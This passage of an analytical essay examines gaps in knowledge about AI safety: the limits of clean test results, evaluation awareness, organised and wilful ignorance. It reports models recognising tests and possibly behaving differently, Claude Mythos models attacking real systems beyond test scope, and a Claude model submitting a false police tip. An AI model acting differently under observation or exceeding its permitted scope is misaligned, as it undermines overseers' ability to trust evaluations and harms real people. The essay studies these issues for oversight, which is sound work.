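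Testers often have fewer independent trials than they think. Suppose they write 100 scenarios and run each ten times. If the model always reacts to a given scenario in the same way, the thousand runs provide only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3%.

Engineers in other fields avoid needing so many trials by testing a product's parts and calculating how they behave together. AI developers have no blueprint for doing this, so they rely more heavily on trials. They can also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment and that a rare failure may take a long time to observe. The company therefore has AI agents repeatedly alter tasks and settings to provoke misbehaviour. This finds failures faster than random sampling, but when it finds none, no simple formula converts that result into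 a failure rate.

### When a model can recognise a test

The formula assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. This assumption is safer for bricks than for language models, which may behave differently when they are being tested. Models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five closed questions about every record, such as whether it came from a test, and the share of answers that pointed to a test became the record's score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored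 between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 records from 61 sources. The best of its nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which the AI acted as an agent. Li and colleagues found that all the models they tested rated real sessions with Claude as more lifelike than real sessions with other AIs, so a benchmark that mixes records in this way partly measures who wrote them. The models still did far better than chance after Li and colleagues corrected for this.

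Such studies show what models can do when asked, but not how often they think about tests unprompted. In a test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that in 96% of episodes the model considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic had also noticed that the model voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and said that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

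The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects a test when it works for real customers. If it does so just as often, its suspicion does not distinguish tests from real use, and the tests may still be representative. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some dangers arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody is likely to give a model today, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. If people later gave models such tasks in earnest, the same suspicion would probably arise.

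The most important question is whether the suspicion changes what the model does. To investigate this, Anthropic had an AI investigator read the model's internal activity during an automated audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the result from the company's system card, the document that accompanies a release. In 43% of audit transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

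Suppose that a model recognises 900 of 1,000 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 100 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper bound on its failure rate in such situations is 3% instead of 0.3%. If it recognised every trial, even three million trials would give no bound. Nobody has shown that any model behaves this neatly, but the example shows why more trials cannot substitute for realistic ones.

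A model can also mistake real use for a test. A model with an AUROC of about 0.88 might correctly flag 80% of tests and wrongly flag 20% of real uses. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, a million conversations will contain 1,000 tests, of which the model flags 800, and 999,000 real uses, of which it flags almost 200,000. About 250 of its flags would therefore be wrong for every one that was right. A model that treats tests as having no stakes could do real damage in the conversations it wrongly flags.

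In July 2026, AISI was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyber attacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test, and so look safer than they are. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so those tests made the models look worse than they were. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the results remained useful for comparing models, but were less useful for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

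### Gaps that research has closed

OpenAI's comparison shows that researchers can find out how closely tests resemble use, at least for behaviour common enough for them to count. In 2025 Anthropic answered the harder question of whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done unusually well in safety tests only because it recognised them as tests. The model had told the testers in about 13% of cases that it thought they were testing it. Asking the model would not have settled the question, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

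Anthropic's researchers therefore examined the model's internal activity and found patterns linked to ideas such as fake or suspicious content. These patterns had grown stronger during training. The researchers weakened them and repeated some of the tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognising the tests explained only part of the improvement.

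The experiment left some uncertainty, because the researchers could weaken only the patterns they found, and the model may recognise tests in other ways. Still, researchers now have part of the answer to whether an AI is behaving well only because it suspects a test, which a sceptic in 2020 could have claimed nobody would ever learn. The approach is not limited to one company's models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study of six models with public weights, in which a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7, using only the models' internal activity.

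AISI used a different method to learn why Mythos 5 had acted against real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original test as a simulation and ran the model in it. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Confusion about what was real cannot fully explain its behaviour, however, because it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

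Other studies measure "uplift", or how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Anthropic gave experts 16 hours to work on a demanding scientific task with Mythos 5.2, one group on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card's results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth exercise said they could not have done the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. However, no report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

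The exercise put rough numbers on a vague worry, but these are estimates, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 the evaluation group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks done by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to prefer a comparison group to participants' opinions. Anthropic could have added a comparison group to its exercise by giving some of the experts the same task without the model.

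Research can also reduce uncertainty without settling a decision. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's own research. Mowshowitz cites a central estimate of 1.88 times for the actual speed-up, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. No one could have given an estimate this precise a few years ago, but the interval includes 2, so it is still unclear whether the speed-up has reached the threshold.

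### Capabilities nobody tested and systems that interact

The argument from clean tests also requires a complete list of harms, which no developer can be sure of having. As Rescher observes, the empty squares in a crossword show how much is missing, but nothing comparable shows the extent of our ignorance. A developer that has run 90% of its planned tests therefore cannot know what share of the harms that matter those tests cover.

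Testers have sometimes discovered properties they were not looking for. One of the first signs of evaluation awareness came in 2024, when Anthropic was testing whether Claude 3 Opus could find a sentence in a long text. Its answer included a comment that someone might have inserted the sentence as a joke or to see whether it was paying attention. AI safety researchers had already written about the possibility that an AI might behave differently under observation, which fits Smithson's account of ignorance, since that account would suggest that an unknown unknown for one group can be familiar to another.

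AISI's July 2026 test was meant to measure hacking skill, but it also showed what the model would do given the opportunity. The behaviour it revealed occurred in about 21% of runs, so ten runs would have given a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. But the testers had to put the model in a setting where the behaviour could occur, and then notice it.

Statistics can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. A method that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If testers have recorded 2,000 failures, and 40 kinds have turned up only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2%. The estimate does not show what the new failure will be, and it holds only if the testers go on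 sampling in the same way, so it does not cover failures that occur only outside the laboratory.

Interactions between AI systems are harder still. A test of one model cannot reveal an effect that appears only when several act together, such as the rising prices in the example of the two shops' agents. A hundred different agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the result may also depend on how many copies of each are running. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that OpenAI found agents in one of its security tests exchanging messages that the researchers had not expected. This is a single press account of one case, so it does not show how common such behaviour is. It does show that researchers can observe groups of agents in a laboratory, so research can uncover at least some of these effects.

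### Whether science increases ignorance

Since each of these discoveries raised new questions, research may seem to leave people knowing a smaller share of what there is to know. Ravetz held that relevant ignorance grows even faster than knowledge. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann made the milder claim in *Risk* (1991) that the more people know, the better they know what they do not know, and the more aware of risk they become. This helps explain why an evaluation that finds nothing alarming can still leave officials more worried than before.

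In *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, the philosopher Torsten Wilholt (2020) thinks that the stronger claim confuses ignorance with awareness of it. His example, from the philosopher Anna Leuschner, is that climate scientists do not know exactly how cloud formation affects the world's climate. People in the Stone Age did not know this either, and research only made people aware of their ignorance. Wilholt calls the ignorance that people are aware of "conscious" and the rest "opaque". Conscious ignorance grows as science advances, but total ignorance shrinks unless people forget or wrongly reject something they once knew.

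Wilholt regards becoming aware of a gap in knowledge as progress in itself, because scientists can investigate only questions that they are able to ask. It is also quite demanding, because a person has to understand the question and realise both that it has an answer and that they do not know it. Columbus failed on the last point when he asked how far it was from the Canary Islands to Japan. He thought he had a good estimate, but the true distance was almost five times as great. Similarly, an official who mistakes a model's score on a hacking test for the probability of an attack has asked a sensible question but does not realise that it is still open.

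Wilholt's reply works well for clouds but is less convincing for what Ravetz called man-made ignorance. Wilholt means that what nobody knows tomorrow will be only a part of what nobody knows today. He cannot mean that the number of unknowns falls, because there are infinitely many. But when a company trains a new model, it creates new facts about how that model behaves, and nobody knows most of them, so tomorrow's unknowns include some that were not among today's.

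Wilholt could answer that these facts were already true in conditional form. It was true in 1900 that CFCs would destroy ozone if released, and the output of any given set of weights follows from mathematics, apart from the random choice of words. This answer saves the theory but makes ignorance less interesting, because nobody in 1900 needed to know what CFCs would do. If we count only missing knowledge that would matter to a decision, a new technology does increase ignorance.

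Ravetz and Wilholt are therefore each right about a different activity. Studying an existing model reduces ignorance about it, even if researchers end up with more questions, while building a new model increases ignorance. AI companies do both at once, and whether ignorance grows or shrinks overall depends partly on how fast they release new models compared with how fast anyone can study them.

### What would show that a gap is permanent

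The best evidence that nobody can know something is a proof. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever stop running. Later results extended this to most other questions about what programs do. These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but a proof about one particular program is still possible, and engineers have produced such proofs for some fairly small ones. The theorems therefore don't show that nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI, although people sometimes cite them for that claim. It is not yet known whether anyone can produce such a proof for a large neural network.

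A gap in knowledge can also be permanent for physical reasons, as when an event leaves no trace. This is rarer in AI than it seems, because a developer can keep logs, save earlier versions of a model and rerun an input with the same random numbers. If records are missing, it is usually because of how the company organises its work: somebody chose not to keep them or did not think of it.

Repeated failure to learn something is weaker evidence that it cannot be known. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, the scientists Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had identified elements in the sun from its light. Comte had reasoned that nobody could fetch a sample, and did not foresee a method that worked without one. "Nobody has found a way, so there is no way" has the same form as "we found no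 harm, so the system is safe", and both arguments are only as good as the search behind them. People have been trying to understand the inner workings of large language models for only a few years, which is a short search by the standards of science.

The claim that a gap in knowledge is only provisional should not be trusted automatically either. Wehling points out in his chapter in the Leopoldina volume that some questions about hazards may stay open because observation can neither prove the danger possible nor rule it out. Anyone who calls such a gap provisional should be able to name the study that would close it, say roughly when the results will arrive and describe a result that would change their mind. Researchers can do this for the effect of evaluation awareness on a given model, because they can compare the model's behaviour in tests and in real use, or weaken its recognition of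 tests and measure what changes. Nobody has yet described a convincing study of the combined effect of millions of agents on an economy, so calling that effect "not yet known" currently rests more on hope than on a research plan.

A gap in knowledge can also be permanent in practice, even though every question in it has an answer, if the answers come too late for the decisions that depend on them. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, and that newer models may easily spot test environments that seemed realistic to older ones. Researchers may therefore answer each question about a model only after the company has replaced it. Similarly, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing, quoted by Mowshowitz, that it has in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened,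 and that it may do so again.

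## Ignorance produced by the way work is organised

Some gaps in knowledge persist because closing them is nobody's job. Suppose a company's support staff know that Portuguese-speaking customers complain about the drug doses its model recommends, and its testers know that they have checked medical advice only in English. If the two groups never talk, nobody at the company knows that the model may be dangerous for Portuguese-speaking patients.

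This is organised ignorance, which results from how people divide work, funding and responsibility, whether or not anyone intends it. It differs from wilful ignorance because nobody in the example suspects the truth and avoids it, and from secrecy because nobody has the fact and withholds it. An investigator who demanded the company's files would find complaints and a test plan, but would still have to connect them.

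*Organised ignorance* (Knudsen, Pors and Bakken, 2023) introduces several studies of how the organisation of work produces ignorance. Ursula Plesner and Lise Justesen examined a prestigious digitalisation project that failed to deliver the savings its backers had promised. Almost everyone involved helped to deny the failure, for different reasons and without agreeing to do so. Another study followed managers in a public administration that had an AI system for advising unemployed people. The managers did not know how the system worked, so they relied on hopes and imagined unemployed people who were highly motivated and read Danish without difficulty.

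The digitalisation project is close to wilful ignorance, since people have to notice a failure before they can deny it. The managers are a clearer case of ignorance produced by the way work is organised. As Knudsen and colleagues observe, the obvious answer to "what do you not know?" is "I do not know", so researchers have to study an organisation's routines instead of relying on interviews.

### Organised irresponsibility and the burden of proof

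Beck's "organised irresponsibility" describes a similar problem with accountability. One of his examples is a lead-crystal factory in Altenstadt, Bavaria. Dust containing lead and arsenic fell on the town, and nobody denied that it came from the factory's chimneys. The court still offered to drop the charges in return for a fine of 10,000 marks. A mitigating circumstance was that three other glassworks nearby gave off the same pollutants. Beck concluded that the more chimneys there are, the less likely anyone is to be held responsible for the pollution.

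Mythen and Walklate explain the term differently, as the tendency of institutions to continue countermeasures that cannot control the danger. The two meanings are compatible, since courts and inspectors keep using procedures for harms with a single culprit even when a harm has four culprits.

Beck traced the problem to "relations of definition", a phrase modelled on Karl Marx's "relations of production". These are the rules that determine who decides whether something is dangerous, who has to prove it and to whom, what standard of evidence applies, and who compensates the victims. A rule that residents must trace their rashes to one particular chimney protects all four factories. Requiring each factory to show that its smoke is harmless would protect the residents instead, even if knowledge of the chemistry stayed the same.

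Rules about who has to prove what also influence what people find out. Suppose that a chatbot makes some lonely teenagers more depressed. If critics have to prove this before a regulator can act, they need a study but lack the conversation logs to do it, and the company that holds the logs doesn't need to do one. The ignorance can then last even if nobody wants it. If the company instead had to show before release that the effect was small, it would have a reason to investigate.

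Shifting the burden of proof would keep useful products off the market if regulators required proof that a general-purpose model is harmless in every use, because nobody can provide it. Regulators can instead ask for evidence about specific harms, but this would miss any harms that nobody has identified.

### Research that nobody does

The sociologist Scott Frickel and colleagues use the term "undone science" for research that community groups or social movements say they need but nobody funds or completes. *Undone Science* (2010) includes the case of people living near oil refineries and chemical plants who collected air samples in cheap home-made buckets. Each sample covered a few minutes, while the official standards used averages over much longer periods. Officials could therefore disregard the readings, and the continuous monitoring that would have met their standard was often missing.

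The requirement that somebody has asked for the research is important. Without it, every study that nobody has thought of would count as undone.

Finding undone science in AI requires a count of what researchers do study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

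They then searched the title and abstract of every paper in the collection for words linked to high-stakes uses and effects, such as "hospital" or "persuasion". Many papers have authors at several institutions, so each institution received credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. The table gives these adjusted counts.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
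| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Universities produced 217 papers on the high-stakes subjects combined and companies produced 67, about 6% and 4% of their respective output. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them. Lawsuits had already accused Character.AI of designing addictive bots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, so research on these topics meets Frickel's condition that somebody has asked for it.

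The percentages somewhat overstate the neglect because they are shares of all research on generative AI, most of which has nothing to do with safety. The keywords are also crude. Only 26% of the medical papers were about safety, and a paper on a real danger may use none of the keywords. The count excludes research that companies never published and ends before their incident reports of 2026.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, meaning catastrophes that could end humanity. Their figures partly support the commercial explanation. The universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but almost seven for every company paper on misinformation. The companies published nearly as many papers as the universities on accuracy, where mistakes annoy paying customers.

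But universities, which don't sell chatbots, also gave only 6% of their papers to these subjects. Lack of data better explains their choice. Companies have detailed logs, while outside researchers mostly rely on press-reported incidents and a few old collections of conversations. Strauss and colleagues call this opacity "not accidental", because logs can expose a company to lawsuits. If so, the companies are withholding information on purpose. A university researcher who therefore picks a subject with better data isn't hiding anything, but the resulting gap in the literature is still a case of organised ignorance.

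### Information lost between departments

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on the cold morning of 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket. In her study of the case, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps its members from knowing and understanding what is going on. This can happen without anyone deliberately keeping a secret. Specialists write reports that others cannot fully judge, managers shorten them for their superiors, and doubts are lost in the summaries.

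The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, discussed the cold with NASA managers by telephone. They compared only the flights on which heat had damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather, so the comparison looked inconclusive. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. O-rings had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. NASA and Morton Thiokol already had all 24 results. The senior officials who gave final permission to launch never heard about the discussion.

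Ignorance explains only part of the Challenger disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at both NASA and the contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. The managers who overruled them knew of their objection. Better communication would have informed senior officials, but it would not have given the engineers a veto.

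Information has been lost between AI organisations in a similar way. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations while being tested for hacking skill. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The model's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

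Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts (records of what the models did) on 23 July, although the earliest of these three incidents dated from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch in which the models also had internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found that batch, which contained a fourth incident, a break-in from January that nobody at the company had known about.

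Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. At a minute each, reading them all would take one person some 4,000 years of full-time work. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found no further incident of similar severity. Because a company can now have AI read its records, their volume is a weaker excuse for not knowing what they contain than it was for NASA.

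### Lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from disasters such as Challenger and Chernobyl, and argue that AI developers have yet to learn them. Organisations underestimate risk when knowledge of it is scattered. They reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush and discourage bad news. They assume that a system is safe because each of its parts works, and they push responsibility down to operators and users. The paper's main criticism is that developers treat good scores, such as a high AUC (also called AUROC), as proof of safety.

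One of its AI examples is a program that American health care providers used to choose patients for extra care. The developers were worried about racial bias, but they used the cost of past treatment to measure how ill people were. Less money goes to Black patients than to white patients with the same illness, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs without anyone having to hide anything.

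Silicon Valley Bank, another of the paper's cases, looks more like wilful ignorance. Its risk staff found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, which then changed the assumptions in its risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Because it already had the information, the remedy would be to protect the risk staff.

Kroll and colleagues chose organisations that had suffered disasters, so their cases cannot show how often haste and a dislike of bad news lead to disaster. Many companies with these habits never have one. Investigators can still use the cases to decide where to look.

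### Developer, deployer and user

A company that trains a model often sells access to another company, the deployer, which builds the model into a product for its own customers. Strauss and colleagues note that the safeguards in a developer's own chatbot may be missing when a deployer connects to the model directly. It is then up to the deployer to add them, and there is little published research on how many do so, or how well. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations covered users of its own app but not its business customers. Because the developer knew the model and the deployers knew their customers, neither was well placed to see how those customers and the model interacted.

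Firms that deploy AI often admit that they only partly understand it. Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026), in *The end of theory?*, cite a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 34% of financial firms said they completely understood the AI they used and 46% said they partly did. A finance professional told them about models that give "length of employment" as a reason for turning down a loan. This doesn't tell applicants whether they have been in the job too long or not long enough, so they cannot easily challenge the decision.

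When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman with a bicycle in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. The driver was not paying proper attention, but Kroll and colleagues stress that people make poor backups for automation because their attention drifts when they have nothing to do.

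Blaming one person can end an inquiry too early. That did not happen here, because staff at the National Transportation Safety Board, a US government agency, investigate accidents without deciding who is guilty. They examined Uber's software and management as well as the driver.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic ran an automated process in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model opened a page where the Philadelphia police collect tips about an unsolved murder. It filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the page described no suspect and that the model left the name and contact fields blank.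 Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The danger came from combining the random choice of pages with this list of forbidden actions, though neither looks reckless by itself. A random page may belong to the police, and a model may not classify a false statement to the police as "destructive".

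Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable.

The police also had a record of the tip. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they found it in the site's files after Anthropic contacted them. It was marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. This spared detectives a false lead, but it also meant they had no reason to ask where the message came from. Both organisations had the evidence on file for 72 days without knowing what had happened.

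Those 72 days fit the definition of organised ignorance, but the next nine do not, because Anthropic knew by then and had not told the police. A company may have good reasons to spend some days checking its facts, but it is still withholding information during that time.

Anthropic had already had a warning that its models might have reached real systems, and on 23 July, five days after the tip, it stopped all its cyber evaluations for that reason. The process that produced the tip was not a cyber evaluation. According to the police account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the company ended that process only after discovering the tip. The search of 481 million transcripts, which Anthropic described on 9 September, was for break-ins, and such a search can easily miss a short message in a public form. Someone may have considered the web-page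 process and judged it harmless, in which case this would be an example of poor judgement more than of ignorance.

On the day of Anthropic's report, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. In Beck's terms, this changes the relations of definition, because it reduces a company's freedom to decide whom to tell. But a company can report only what it has noticed, so a duty to notify might have shortened the nine days but not the 72 days, which only a duty to check the transcripts could have shortened.

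### Objections and tests

Every organisation divides its work, so after any accident an investigator can find someone who lacked a fact that someone else had. Critics can fairly object that organised ignorance can't explain a particular accident if it can be found in all of them. Knudsen and colleagues come close to this problem when they cite Donald MacKay's view of information as a selection, which leaves everything else out of view. If all knowledge produces ignorance in this way, calling a particular gap "organised" adds nothing.

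The concept is useful only if it is limited to cases where people would have known the fact if they had organised the work differently, with reasonable effort. Challenger meets this condition, because the engineers needed only a chart of 24 flights. The ozone hole does too, because NASA's staff could have assigned someone to check the readings that their filter rejected. The case of the chemists who first made CFCs is much less clear.

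Division of labour also creates knowledge. Nobody could train, test and secure a frontier model alone, and specialists find things that generalists miss. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in because it was preparing records for an outside evaluator, so involving another organisation removed some ignorance. The remedy is therefore often to add the job of comparing what different teams know. Whoever does this job needs some power. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality.

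An ordinary oversight is a mistake that a particular person could have avoided within the existing arrangements, as when a tester forgets to tick a box. Several kinds of evidence help distinguish it from organised ignorance. Dated messages and files may show that different teams each had part of the answer and that nobody had the job of combining the parts. If the same gap returns after new people take over, the arrangement is a more likely cause than the individuals. Investigators can also compare companies that do similar work but divide it differently, to see which notice problems sooner.

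Repetition can mislead, though. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same partner, so one wrong setting that people copied could explain them all. The late discoveries are better evidence that the way work was organised produced the ignorance. Anthropic took months to notice the January and April break-ins and more than two months to notice the July tip, even though the tip came from a different kind of test. This suggests that no one had the job of routinely checking what models did on the open internet. Internal messages could still prove otherwise, for instance by showing that someone had the job and neglected it.

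Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations and added a validation step to the kind of testing that produced the tip. A model in such a test can no longer send a false tip, but this also means the company cannot learn whether it would now notice one sooner. A better check would be to plant harmless forbidden actions in its test records, without telling the reviewers, and count the days until someone reports them.

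## Choosing not to find out

A company might decide against planting forbidden actions in its test records because it suspects that its reviewers would miss them. It would then never learn how slow they are, and nobody could later prove that it had known. This is wilful ignorance. A person or company is wilfully ignorant of a fact if three conditions hold:

1. They suspect it, or at least take the possibility seriously.
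2. They could find out at an acceptable cost.
3. They refrain because of what knowing would bring, such as blame, expense or a duty to act.

A tester who means to run a check and forgets is careless but not wilfully ignorant, because the likely result played no part in the omission. A manager who reads bad results and still comes to believe that the product is safe is self-deceived, holding a false belief against the evidence, whereas a wilfully ignorant manager leaves the question open. Executives who hide the results already know them, so they are not wilfully ignorant either. The same company can do several of these things in turn, for instance by avoiding a study for years and then hiding a bad result that turns up by accident.

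The term "wilful blindness" sounds like a contradiction. The anthropologists Bovensiepen and Pelkmans (2020) observe in *Dynamics of wilful blindness* that if people truly will their blindness, they must already see what they are avoiding. They therefore treat it as a spectrum from calculated avoidance to unthinking habit. The contradiction disappears if one separates suspicion from knowledge, since a person can suspect something and choose to learn no more. Habit is harder to fit in, because if it counts as wilful, the word no longer implies blame. This is why the three conditions require a reason for not looking. Criminal law, where the term originated, has its own test.

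### Experiments on declining to look

Economists study this behaviour with a simple game, which Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) introduced in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Each participant chooses between option A and option B, and the choice determines what the participant and an anonymous stranger are paid. The payments come in two versions:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger | $5 each |
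| Version 2 | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger |

One group knew that they were playing version 1, and 74% of them chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four dollars more. Another group knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but they could click a button for free to learn which one they were playing. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 44% did not click, and that 86% of those took the $6. Of the people who clicked and learned that they were playing version 1, only 25% took it.

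The harm in this game comes from not clicking. People who do not click give the stranger $3 on average whichever option they choose, so B is no kinder than A. People who click and then do what is best for the stranger always give $5, and they earn $5.50 on average instead of $6. Not clicking therefore earns the chooser 50 cents more on average and costs the stranger $2.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind and found that 40% of participants declined the information. People chose generously 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them. The rate of generous choices fell from 55% to 39%, according to *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*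 (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 published studies that used Dana, Weber and Kuang's game and found that the share of people who stayed ignorant varied widely, from 16% to 73%.

Some participants may have skipped the information out of laziness or inattention. Vu and colleagues answer that people who asked for the information were seven points more likely to be generous than people who received it without asking. Confusion alone would not produce that difference, but the difference does not prove that people were looking for an excuse, because someone who will take the $6 regardless has no use for the information and needs no excuse. Better evidence, which Grossman and Hua cite, is that people readily look when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice.

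Spiekermann mentions a more charitable reading, in which some participants sincerely think that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. But they could easily have found out by pressing a button for free, and Spiekermann argues that people have a duty to inquire when the facts are easy to get and would probably lead to a better choice.

These experiments don't measure how often companies choose not to find out. As Big Think points out, the participants came overwhelmingly from Europe and the United States, and they made one-off decisions in a laboratory. A company decides repeatedly and through many people, its records may become public, and a safety test requires more than a click. The larger stakes might make people investigate more, to avoid serious harm, or less, to protect large profits.

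The experiments show that many ordinary people will avoid a fact for a dollar, so avoidance doesn't require a conspiracy or an unusually bad person. Small details of the set-up also matter. In one study Grossman and Hua describe, far fewer people stayed ignorant when the game showed the information by default. A developer could copy this by running its safety tests automatically and requiring someone to sign off on skipping one.

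### How organisations avoid knowledge

In a company, the person who suspects a problem may not be the person who could order a study of it. Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, describe how avoidance can arise among such people without an order from the top. They consider how strongly people want not to know and how hard it would be to find out, which gives four situations:

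| | Easy to find out | Hard to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Weak wish not to know | Transformable | Ambiguous |
| Strong wish not to know | Defensive | Reified |

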